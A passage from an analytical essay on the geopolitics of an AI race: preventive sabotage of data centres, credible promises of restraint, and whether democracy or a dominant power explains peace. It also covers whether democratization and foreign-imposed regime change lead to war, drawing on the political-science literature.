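Some of the highest estimates of this risk come from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) forecasts that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. The sabotage would begin with cyberattacks on data centres and might escalate to physical strikes on computing and power infrastructure. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it could be useful, because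 the threat of sabotage would push both sides to develop AI slowly and together.

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, the estimated chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack is 60%. If that happened too, the estimated chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war is also 60%. Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that such attacks would hold the United States back.

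The same figures imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage and a 17% chance of sabotage after which the United States refuses to back down. These are not estimates of the chance of war, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and cut cables as sabotage along with missile strikes, and considers the milder actions far more likely. The percentages are one analyst's guesses, but they show how someone could expect sabotage and still think open war improbable.

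Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI quotes four variables from a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

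Most of these variables correspond to parts of the model above. The expected shift is *s*, the cost is *c*, and a government that thinks conflict is inevitable will also expect a large *L*. But the model assumes that a war settles the contest, whereas an attack on data centres might only delay the leader and give it a reason to retaliate. An attack that is likely to fail is much less attractive, even to a government that fears losing the race.

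According to the same excerpts, Burdette and Demelash consider an attack most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. Amodei and Aschenbrenner predict much the same things. If they convinced Beijing as well as Washington, they would make a preventive attack more likely. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, in which they must either explain to governments how much powerful AI could change the world or mostly avoid the subject.

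Rendall and colleagues take a middle position. They doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, because an AI race could turn a crisis there into a war.

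The hope that leaders will dismiss the whole subject already looks weak. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump declaring in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Data centres have also become military targets. Iran, which was already at war, bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

A surprise missile attack on the United States purely to stop an AI project still seems unlikely, mainly because it could lead to nuclear war and might not stop the project for long. Covert sabotage is more plausible, and so is a war over Taiwan that China fights early partly because it fears falling behind in AI. An article by Burdette and three colleagues, summarized in a newsletter from the American research organization RAND, lists preventive war among six ways AI could cause a war, but its title adds that AI probably won't cause one.

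### Do democracies start preventive wars?

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival's. This matters for the democratic peace argument because, if the entente strategy worked, a democracy would hold the monopoly and might attack China to stop it from catching up.

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), the political scientist Randall Schweller made the best-known argument that democracies do not wage preventive wars against rising challengers. In his account, only autocracies attack while they are still ahead. A democracy that is losing its lead instead comes to terms with a democratic challenger, or looks for allies against an autocratic one.

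The early Cold War supports the view that a democracy with a military lead would not use it to attack a rival. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, although some Americans argued for an attack. This is the closest historical parallel to a democracy getting powerful AI first. But the United States had few bombs in those years, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. A large lead in AI might remove these military constraints.

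Several later cases count against Schweller's claim. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, after Egypt arranged to buy large quantities of Soviet-bloc weapons that threatened to change the military balance. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it began operating, though a single raid is not a war. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries first when they had the chance, according to a RAND study. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, partly over weapons it feared Iraq might later use or pass on. The main public arguments for the 2026 war with Iran were also preventive.

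Schweller's defenders can answer that he meant shifts of power between major states, and that these democracies attacked weaker opponents. That narrower claim may be true, but it depends on few cases, and nuclear weapons could explain those since 1945 as well as democracy can. It would also do little to reassure China, because a China that had fallen far behind in AI would look more like Iraq or Iran than like an equal, unless its nuclear weapons still worked.

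Even if Schweller was right, a democratic lead carries a risk, because the state losing ground would be an autocracy, the kind of state he thought might attack. If China pulled ahead, his theory implies that the United States would look for allies instead. On this one point, a Chinese lead would be safer than an American one. That is no reason to want a Chinese lead, which could bring conquest or permanent tyranny, but it does mean that a peaceful democracy can still be in a pair of countries that is likely to fight.

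### Would China believe a promise of restraint?

The United States might lower the risk by convincing China that it would not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines *trampling* as threatening another country's survival with an AI-enabled advantage, and examines how the United States could, before anyone has that advantage, credibly promise not to trample.

A government that planned to dominate China would promise not to, just as a government with no such plan would, since both would want to avoid being attacked first. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps its word only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. If it stood to gain 100 points from domination and lose 10 from the damage to its reputation, it would make the promise, wait and then break it. Spending money in advance to show good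 faith would not help, because the aggressive government would be willing to spend it too.

American intentions could also change. Patell and Guest warn that new people may come to power, or that the same people may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. Democracy makes a change of leadership more likely because voters can replace their leaders. China has a recent example in Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, which the previous administration had negotiated.

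Audience costs should make a democracy's promises more believable, but they may be small when the promise was to an adversary. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking such a promise, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Tomz and Weeks's experiment gives that doubt some support, because a majority of their American respondents supported a preventive strike on an autocracy. Foreign governments could not hold the president to the promise either, because a country with a decisive advantage would no longer need their goodwill.

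As some evidence on the other side, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which found that audience costs can make assurances credible. However, people who disapprove of a broken promise in a survey might still accept one that made their country dominant, and no experiment can recreate stakes that large.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close the gaps that let presidents hide covert action from most of its members. The wording of any such law would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A fast attack by AI-enabled weapons might meet neither condition.

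Stronger measures would restrict America's freedom to act. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked China. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. China would still have to be sure that there were no secret data centres or unrestricted weapons elsewhere, and an aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

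Restraint can still be useful without being perfectly credible. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's government. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If that outcome would lower China's payoff by a full point a year, the expected loss is 0.125, above the 0.06 at which an attack with a *c* of 0.45 became worthwhile. If American reassurance cut the last probability from 50% to 20%, the expected loss would fall to 0.05, and China would no longer gain by attacking.

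The example also shows that the timing of a deal matters. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. By then, China would have little doubt that a decisive advantage was coming, and the United States would soon be free to ignore the deal. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise the United States could make before gaining that advantage that would bind it afterwards, but notes that dominating China might still not be worthwhile for the United States.

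Other proposals rely less on the leader's promises. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes reassurance, mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI brings, including new enemy weapons, without staking its security on winning the race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to argue that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend, could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

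These approaches are hard to combine with Amodei's entente strategy, since military superiority, chip controls and subversion would each make China think it had more to lose. A coalition could still keep its chip controls and drop its plans for subversion. This would preserve most of the coalition's lead while giving China less reason to think that the lead would bring down its government.

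## Whether the peace comes from democracy or from a dominant power

If the United States gained a large lead in AI without provoking an attack, the following years might be peaceful simply because nobody could challenge it. Aschenbrenner relies on this idea in *Situational Awareness* when he credits peace and freedom to American "preeminence" and proposes using an AI lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. His argument is about power, whereas democratic peace theory expects two democracies to stay at peace because of their type of government, even if no stronger state is watching over them.

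People easily confuse the two arguments because the strongest state since 1945 has been a democracy, and most other democracies have been its allies. Shared democracy could explain the peace between France and West Germany, for example, in which case the peace did not require American dominance. But American dominance could also explain it, and then the two countries might have stayed at peace even as dictatorships.

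### Democracy as a product of great-power settlements

*Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes* (2015), by the political scientist Patrick McDonald, argues that great powers produced both the democracy and the peace. After a major war, the winners create new states, bring weaker states into hierarchies they lead, and influence how those states are governed. The members of a hierarchy then tend to have similar governments and to stay at peace with each other. If the leader is a democracy, democracy will appear to have caused the peace.

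The clearest example is Europe after 1945, where the United States helped set up a democratic government in West Germany and kept troops there, while the Soviet Union installed communist governments further east. A great power can also protect the governments it prefers long after a settlement. *The domestic consequences of hierarchy in international relations* argues that great powers do this directly, by supporting those governments, and indirectly, by threatening to remove leaders they dislike.

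If a great power makes its clients democracies and also keeps peace among them, a researcher could wrongly credit democracy for the peace. Imagine 30 states, ten of which are clients of a great power that has made them all democracies. Four of the other 20 are also democracies. The 14 democracies form 91 pairs, and 45 of those pairs consist of two clients. Suppose the yearly risk of a dispute is 0.1% for two clients and 1% for any other pair, whatever their governments. Pairs of democracies then have an average risk of about 0.55%, compared with 1% for all other pairs, so democracy appears to cut the risk almost in half even though it has no effect in this example.

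McDonald tested his theory in three ways. He found that the statistical link between democracy and peace varied substantially from one great-power order to another and broke down when he changed the research design to fit his theory. He also found that great powers foster both peace and similar governments within their hierarchies, and concluded that the link between democracy and peace is "spurious". The Strauss Center's *McDonald Takes on Democratic Peace Theory* (2015) reports that he also faulted earlier research for relying on "narrow historical windows" and paying too little attention to how countries become democracies.

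The variation between periods is a real problem for the view that democracy has the same effect everywhere, but it could also mean that democracies changed, as Maoz and Russett suggested. Membership in a hierarchy may also be partly a result of democracy. If western European countries accepted American protection because they trusted another democracy, a study that holds hierarchy constant will underestimate democracy's effect.

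### Evidence from outside the American order

Defenders of the theory often point to the period before American dominance. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025) cites Babst's original finding for 1789 to 1941 and Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali's study of 1816 to 1976, in which pairs of democracies rarely went to war and had fewer disputes. The United States did not lead a large bloc of democracies for most of either period.

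This is a good answer to the claim that American power alone explains the peace, but a weaker answer to McDonald. He dates the apparent peace to the aftermath of the First World War and attributes it to successive great-power settlements, so the relevant evidence comes from before 1914, when there were too few democracies for a firm test. Democracy Action Lab adds that England and France stopped fighting after they established modern electoral systems, but their last war ended in 1815, decades before either country let most men vote.

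Two crises between Britain and the United States are more useful, because no stronger state could order either country to keep the peace. In 1861, an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship, and Britain sent troops to Canada before the United States released the envoys. In 1895, the countries quarrelled over Venezuela's border with British Guiana, and Britain eventually accepted arbitration. McDonald's hierarchies do not explain why the two countries avoided war. Democracy may not explain it either, since Layne examined both crises in a study of near-wars and found little sign of a norm against fighting another democracy.

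Some later wars separate the two explanations more clearly. Britain and Argentina were both American allies when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but a military junta ruled Argentina. El Salvador and Honduras, neither a full democracy, fought a short war in 1969 although both were under strong American influence. A shared protector was not enough to prevent war. These cases fit a theory in which the type of government matters, though they do not show that democracy would have prevented the wars.

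Imai and Lo's 47-fold difference in wars also limits what hierarchy can explain. Suppose wars happen only between states that lack a common protector. For hierarchy to explain the whole difference, at least about 98% of democratic pairs would need a common protector, even if no other pair had one.

The real share during the Cold War was probably much higher. Democracies outside the American alliances included India, Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland. If six of 40 democracies were outside, 28% of pairs of democracies would lack a common protector. McDonald could reply that some neutral countries still depended on American power, as Sweden did when it secretly prepared to receive Western help. But counting such countries as protected would probably not bring the share down to 2%.

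Hierarchy could more easily explain the much smaller difference in militarized disputes, because by the same reasoning the share of democratic pairs without a protector could be as high as 38% to 48%. US dominance may therefore account for much of the calm among American allies, but it is unlikely to be the only reason democracies have fought so few wars with each other.

### A world with one superpower

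McDonald's theory concerns peace within a great power's sphere. Political scientists also debate whether the whole world is more peaceful when there is only one great power, a condition they call *unipolarity*. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American dominance after the Soviet collapse was durable and peaceful. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

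He argues that great powers have often fought over which of them should lead, but that this contest is pointless when one state is far ahead. Other states then gain more by siding with the leader than by forming an alliance against it. The leader can also discourage conflicts between other important states, because everyone knows that the side it joins will win. This reasoning applies whether or not the leader is a democracy.

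Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, accepted that great powers cannot fight each other if there is only one of them. But he argued that unipolarity causes wars between the leader and weak states that refuse to accommodate it. When there are several great powers, a weak state threatened by one can look for protection from another. In a unipolar world it has to protect itself, and the surest way is to acquire nuclear weapons. The leader may attack before the weapons are ready, to keep its ability to coerce the weak state.

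This can happen even if the leader only wants to keep things as they are. A weak state cannot be sure that the leader's intentions will stay the same, so it may arm itself. If the leader tries to change other countries' governments or alliances, those countries face greater danger. If the leader withdraws from the world, it will fight less, but other states may fight each other more.

Monteiro's example of a state without a protector is Iraq in 1991. After its defeat, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said "We don't have a patron anymore", referring to the Soviet Union. Monteiro also predicted that the United States would use force against Iran's nuclear programme if necessary. The 2026 war fits that forecast, although China's strength by then made it doubtful that the United States was still the only great power.

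To show that unipolarity had not been peaceful, Monteiro counted the years in which great powers fought interstate wars:

| | 1816–1945 (several great powers) | 1946–1989 (two) | 1990–2011 (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |

The Cold War figure counts each year once per great power, so it averages the United States with the Soviet Union. Judging by the dates of the fighting in Korea and Vietnam, the United States accounts for about 13 of the 14 great-power years at war. It was therefore at war in about 30% of Cold War years, and its share roughly doubled after 1989 rather than almost quadrupling.

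Even that increase could be partly luck. By Monteiro's count, the United States began fighting in two wars between 1946 and 1989 and four between 1990 and 2011. If all six had been equally likely to start in any of those 66 years, there would be about a 10% chance of four or more starting in the last 22. And 11 of the 13 years at war came after the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measure a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'" and argued that unipolarity had been the most peaceful system ever, citing record lows in measures such as the number of wars and the number of people killed. But he conceded that his 1999 theory had not covered wars between strong and weak states and needed to include the leading state's decision to stay involved in other regions.

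Wohlforth and Monteiro disagree partly because they measure different things. Someone who fears a third world war should care most about Wohlforth's measures, while the government of a weak country on bad terms with the United States should care more about Monteiro's. Wohlforth's evidence does not show that American dominance caused the low number of deaths. Mueller, in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, attributes international order to a general aversion to war that does not depend on the United States. If he is right, a larger American lead might add little to the peace.

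Monteiro found the American record puzzling, because a democracy in an increasingly democratic world should have spent less time at war than earlier great powers. But none of the four wars was against an established democracy, so they do not contradict the dyadic claim. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, argues that Monteiro overlooks the role of domestic politics when he considers which countries a superpower tries to change. American dominance may have made these wars possible while American democracy influenced the choice of targets. But the evidence for that influence is thin, because the weak states that defied the United States were mostly autocracies anyway.

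### A partial lead or a decisive one

Monteiro's theory would stop applying if the leader could destroy every other state's nuclear forces in a first strike, which he considered unlikely. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make such strikes possible, and imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones secretly finding and sabotaging an enemy's nuclear forces. Whether unipolar theory is a useful guide to an AI lead therefore depends largely on whether nuclear deterrence survives.

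If it does, China could still deter an American attack, and Monteiro would expect the wars to be between the United States and states without nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's wish to enforce safety rules could cause more of these wars. A weak state that feared the United States would have a strong reason to develop its own powerful AI, and the United States would have committed itself to stopping it. Wohlforth thought that a superpower could learn from costly wars, as the United States did when it turned to proxy wars and covert operations after Vietnam. If AI weapons kept American losses low, the United States would be under less pressure to learn.

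If AI did overcome nuclear deterrence, China would be in Iraq's position after it lost its Soviet patron, but facing a far stronger opponent. China might give way without a war. But Wohlforth's record of peace comes from years when Russia and China could still deter an invasion, so it is little help in predicting how the United States would behave if no country could.

The lead might also be too short to bring a stable peace. Wohlforth expected other states to stop competing because they could not hope to catch up. Aschenbrenner gives reasons to think China would not reach that conclusion. He believes it could steal the most important algorithms, and notes that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Amodei has also written that it is unclear whether a unipolar world created by AI would last. A lead of a few years could provoke a rival without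 lasting long enough to discourage it from competing. But the lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research, which is why Aschenbrenner and Amodei still think it is worth seeking.

Mateusz, writing for the research organization Convergence Analysis, separates whether American dominance would be good from whether the United States could achieve it. Much stronger countries have often failed to impose a new political order, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Mateusz also considers a lead that would let the United States win a war against China and its partners, but only with sizable losses. Such a lead would improve the American bargaining position but would not let the United States dictate terms.

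Another of Mateusz's examples is North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have violently resisted outsiders with simple weapons. This is weaker evidence than Vietnam and Afghanistan, because India has little to gain by controlling the island and has chosen to leave its people alone. But even Vietnam and Afghanistan mainly show that occupying and governing a country is difficult. A leader that only wanted to disarm China or stop it from building powerful AI might succeed without governing it.

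Mateusz shares Amodei's worry that powerful AI could concentrate power in a few hands and erode democracy at home. Such erosion would undermine an argument based on democracy more than one based on power. The United States might still be powerful enough to keep other great powers from challenging it, but its peace with its allies could no longer rest on shared democracy.

### If the leader were an autocracy

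The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for a world led by an autocracy:

| Explanation | Relations among other states | The leader's relations with weaker states |
|---|---|---|
| Shared democracy | The remaining democracies still rarely fight each other | Each democracy forms a mixed pair with the leader, so their relations are more dangerous |
| Hierarchy (McDonald) | The leader's clients keep the peace, but probably as autocracies | Mostly peaceful while they accept their place |
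| Unipolar stability (Wohlforth) | The leader discourages conflicts between important states | Most go along with the leader |
| Unipolar conflict (Monteiro) | More wars if the leader withdraws | Wars with weak states that resist |

The leader's type of government matters in itself only if democracy explains the peace. Someone who credits the peace to preeminence should therefore expect Chinese preeminence to prevent great-power war about as well as American preeminence. Aschenbrenner credits preeminence with both peace and freedom, but only freedom clearly requires a democratic leader.

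The Soviet bloc offers some evidence that a dominant autocracy can keep its client states from fighting each other. Members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, went to war with each other only when the Soviet Union enforced obedience. It crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and led an invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop political reforms. By contrast, the United States withdrew its troops from France after France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told them to leave.

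The contrast suggests that a democratic leader may tolerate more defiance from other democracies. But France remained an ally and had nuclear weapons, so the United States had less reason to use force and more reason to avoid it. The United States was less tolerant closer to home, sending troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 because it feared a communist takeover.

Another explanation combines power with the character of the leader. According to Monteiro, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry attributes peace under American dominance to strong institutions and other countries' broad acceptance of American leadership. An autocracy might find that acceptance harder to win if its partners could not see how it made decisions or trust it to follow shared rules. This gives advocates a better reason than preeminence alone to prefer a democratic leader, but it also limits how that leader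 can use its power. If the United States used an AI lead to impose rules on other countries without their consent, it would weaken the acceptance that Ikenberry thinks made its dominance peaceful.

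## War during and after democratization

Other countries might accept a democratic leader's dominance without changing their own governments, but Amodei also wants his coalition to promote democracy. A country can spend years between autocracy and democracy. If war is unusually likely during those years, a coalition that used AI to start transitions could cause wars that do more harm than the later peace prevents (premises 8 and 9).

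### How opening up a regime could lead to war

In 1994, President Clinton argued that supporting democracy abroad would help prevent war, since no two democracies had ever fought each other. Mansfield and Snyder, in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002), objected that this ignored the dangers of the transition to democracy. They agreed that a world of mature democracies would probably be more peaceful, but warned about *incomplete democratization*, in which an autocracy becomes a regime with both democratic and autocratic features. They thought this was most likely to lead to war in countries with weak institutions.

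When an autocracy begins to democratize, large numbers of people enter politics at once, but the parties, courts, legislatures and independent newspapers that could manage their competing demands are new or missing. Generals, landowners and industrialists who did well under the old regime fear losing their position. They now need popular support, but they do not want voters to be able to remove them. Nationalism helps with both problems because it lets them claim to speak for the people while calling their opponents traitors.

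Germany before the First World War shows how a government can lose control of the nationalism it encourages. Landowners supported the larger navy that industrialists wanted, and in return industrialists supported tariffs on imported food. The government justified its policies by warning that enemies surrounded Germany. Middle-class groups such as the Navy League believed the warning and complained that the government was doing too little. To keep up with them, the government provoked crises with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. Foreign governments struggled to tell who was in charge. In July 1914, Austria's chief of staff asked whether the chancellor or the head of the army ruled in Berlin.

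Chile went through something similar on a smaller scale. It extended the vote to all male property owners in 1874, and five years later it was in a dispute with Bolivia over taxes on Chilean nitrate companies. President Aníbal Pinto hoped to avoid a war. But opposition parties wanted an issue for the coming elections, mining interests planted pro-war stories in the press, and Pinto came to believe that he had to fight to stay in office.

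Established democracies have nationalists and lobbies too. Mansfield and Snyder think these countries differ from democratizing ones because their voters can find out more about the risks of a reckless policy and can more easily punish the politicians responsible.

### How large is the effect?

To test the theory, Mansfield and Snyder recorded whether each state entered a war in each year from 1816 to 1992, counting colonial wars as well as wars between states. They used Polity scores to class each state as an autocracy, a democracy or in between, and checked whether its class had changed over the previous five years. They measured the strength of each state's institutions with an eleven-point index, which is higher when power is concentrated in the central government and settled rules govern elections and political participation. They also controlled for civil wars, whether the state was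 a major power and how unevenly power was distributed among the major powers.

The table gives the estimated probability that a state would enter a war in a given year, if it was not a major power and had no civil war. The last row follows from their coefficients.

| Strength of central institutions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy to mixed regime | 11.3% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
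| Change to full democracy | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | – |
| No change of regime | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

In states with the weakest institutions in the table, an incomplete transition made war almost five times as likely. The effect was larger when Mansfield and Snyder looked separately at how competitive politics was, how leaders gained power and what limits they faced. When a state with an index of 3 moved from autocracy to the middle category on all three, its odds of war were between nine and ten times those of a similar state that had not changed. This estimate applies to a sweeping transition in a state with weak institutions, not to democratization in general.

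The average state in their data had an index of 5.6. At that level, the model predicts a slightly lower risk of war for a state in an incomplete transition than for a state with no transition. It predicts a higher risk only when the index is below about 5.

Mansfield and Snyder found little evidence that moves towards autocracy led to war, so political upheaval alone does not seem to explain their result. They also checked whether democratizing states started wars or were merely easy targets. States were more likely to start wars in the first year or two after becoming full democracies. After incomplete transitions, the risk of starting a war was clearly higher only when they measured the change of regime over seven years or more. They suggested this was because nationalist campaigns take time to work. But the strength of a state's institutions made no significant difference to whether it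 started a war, which does not fit well with the theory that weak institutions make leaders belligerent.

### The Ottoman cases

Narang and Nelson (2009) reexamined the data in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* and concluded that it did not support the claim that incomplete democratization makes war more likely in states with weak institutions. They found very few cases in which such a state had fought a war during an incomplete transition, and they found that the statistical link between incomplete democratization and war depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War.

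An invented example shows how one episode can matter so much. Suppose that 40 country-years combined an incomplete transition with weak institutions. At the ordinary rate of 2.4%, we would expect about one war. If five occurred, luck would be a poor explanation, because five or more would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But if three of the five came from a single regional crisis, leaving it out would reduce the total to two, and two or more wars would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

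Mansfield and Snyder had tried leaving out the years of the two world wars and the Korean War, and their results held. That check does not address Narang and Nelson's objection, because the wars over Ottoman territory took place just before 1914.

Mansfield and Snyder stood by the theory in their reply, *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions* (2009). They argued that growing political participation and weak institutions give both rising and declining elites a motive and an opportunity to appeal to nationalism, which increases the risk of both civil and international war. Their reply defends the mechanism but does not make up for the shortage of cases.

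The Ottoman Empire also fits the theory poorly because it was mainly a target. It restored its constitution in 1908, Italy attacked it in 1911, and a league of Balkan states attacked it in 1912. Mansfield and Snyder argued in 2002 that such attacks can be consistent with their theory, because neighbours may want to strike a nationalist state while it is temporarily weak. They gave Iran, which Iraq invaded in 1980, as an example of a state attacked during such a transition. They may be right about some of these wars, but if attacks both by and on democratizing states can support the theory, it becomes very hard to refute.

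Later research is mixed. In *Refreshing Our Memory of a Classic*, Bogaards (2023) notes that the results depend heavily on how researchers measure democratization. He cites a 2017 study by Liu that criticizes "excessive pessimism" about its effects on peace, and a 2021 study by Denison and Wiegand that found incomplete democratization was not significantly linked to the use of military force in territorial disputes. Denison and Wiegand think leaders of new democracies have strong reasons to settle such disputes peacefully. By contrast, a study of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh blames Armenia's new democratic government for provoking Azerbaijan with nationalist gestures during a power struggle with the old elite. That study may not be neutral, since Bogaards counts fifteen uses of "outraged" to describe the Azeris.

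In *War and Peace in Space and Time*, which covers 1875 to 1996, Gleditsch and Ward take the more moderate view that democratization reduces the risk of war overall but that uneven transitions can increase it. The German and Chilean cases show that Mansfield and Snyder's mechanism can operate, but the statistics do not show that it does so often enough to make incomplete democratization generally dangerous.

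### Can outsiders create a democracy?

Even if transitions to democracy are safe, premise 7 requires a coalition to be able to bring them about. The best evidence on this comes from the most extreme method, *foreign-imposed regime change*, in which another government removes a country's leader by force or coercion and the country remains formally independent. Downes and Monten (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied 70 such cases from the twentieth century, drawn from a list of 107 since 1816.

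Governments may intervene mostly in poor and divided countries, which would have struggled to become democracies anyway. If so, a simple comparison with the rest of the world would make existing problems look like effects of the intervention. Downes and Monten therefore used *matching*, which compares each country where a foreign power removed the leader with countries that were similar beforehand but kept their leaders.

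In their Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten found that countries with foreign-imposed leaders became little more democratic on average and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Interventions by democracies worked no better than those by autocracies, and American interventions worked no better than those by other democracies.

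Interventions that removed a leader but left the rest of the regime in place had the worst record. The new ruler often had few supporters at home, depended on the foreign power and did not want to risk an election. The shah of Iran after 1953 and Augusto Pinochet in Chile after 1973 are examples. Intervention worked better when the foreign power also built democratic institutions, for example by organizing elections, but only in countries that already had a developed economy, few ethnic or social divisions, and some earlier experience of democracy.

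West Germany and Japan had industrial economies and little ethnic or linguistic diversity when the United States occupied them in 1945. The Allies also restored democracy in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but these countries already had democratic traditions. Iraq, with its sectarian divisions, was a much harder place to build a democracy after 2003. Downes and Monten call it a paradox that the weak and poor states easiest to overthrow are also the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

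Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, finds Downes and Monten's argument persuasive but thinks their choice of cases may have influenced the result. Across all 6,618 of their observations, building institutions had a strong positive link with democracy, but in the matched comparison the link was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Their list leaves out foreign interventions that did not remove the leader, such as peacekeeping after civil wars and American pressure on El Salvador to liberalize in the 1980s, some of which ended in democracy. It also leaves out failures, such as American support for the rebels in Angola, so a broader list might not change the conclusion.

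Newer studies of imposed regime change are no more encouraging. Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2023) examines two centuries of cases and finds that it makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and does not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening country and the target. In an earlier article, quoted in Farrell's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011), Downes estimated that more than 40% of the affected countries had a civil war within ten years. Some of them might have had one anyway, but Downes argues that intervention adds to the risk by favouring some groups and alienating others, usually without the foreign power understanding local politics well enough to predict the backlash. A 2020 literature review from the Cato Institute, *More Things Change More They Stay Same*, also concludes that forcible regime change rarely achieves its goals.

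### Helping a movement or imposing a government

AI could assist in this kind of regime change, for example by disabling a government's communications during a coup or finding a leader in hiding. That might make the leader easier to remove, but it would not give the successor popular support or make the country less divided. If a coalition used AI this way, Downes and Monten's findings would apply almost directly.

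They apply much less to a foreign government that helps people inside a country change their own regime. A protest movement that uses a foreign AI system to avoid censorship still has to win supporters at home, and those supporters can hold its leaders to account. The difference is who chooses the new government and whose support keeps it in power. An independent movement could lose its independence if it came to rely on foreign AI for its security, money and communications, because the foreign power could then threaten to cut it off.

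Open foreign help can also damage a democratic movement. Mansfield and Snyder describe how threatened elites accuse their opponents of treasonous links with foreign enemies. That accusation would be easier to believe if a rival power openly adopted Amodei's aim of weakening autocracies from the inside. Secret help carries the same risk if it is discovered.

### Uncensored information and advice for dissidents

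Amodei suggested in 2024 that democracies could offer information and AI services that autocracies "lack the technical ability to block or monitor". Mansfield and Snyder's research gives this idea some support, because they think nationalist elites benefit from controlling the news. In 1920s Germany, a single wire service supplied slanted news to the newspapers of most smaller towns. The service's owner led the largest nationalist party at the time, and the newspapers' readers later became an important part of Hitler's electorate. An AI system that the owner did not control could have given those readers another source of information.

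But people can also use a freer press to spread nationalism, as they did in Turkey in 1974. Turkey had returned to elections the year before, and its government was a coalition of socialists and Islamists who agreed on little except a tough policy towards Cyprus. Greek nationalists then overthrew the elected Cypriot government to unite the island with Greece. Turkish newspapers, many allied with parties, demanded action. Each coalition partner feared that caution would hand power to the other or to the army, and Turkey invaded. Mansfield and Snyder concede that a different kind of Turkish government might also have invaded.

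Earlier research suggests that civil wars are most common in partly democratic countries. Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues (2016) found in *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* that this pattern came from freedom of speech and assembly, not from elections. Countries with cleaner elections had fewer civil wars. This does not mean that censorship prevents civil war, since governments may relax censorship when they are already losing control. But it suggests that opening up information without making elections fairer could leave a country in the partly democratic range, where civil war is most likely.

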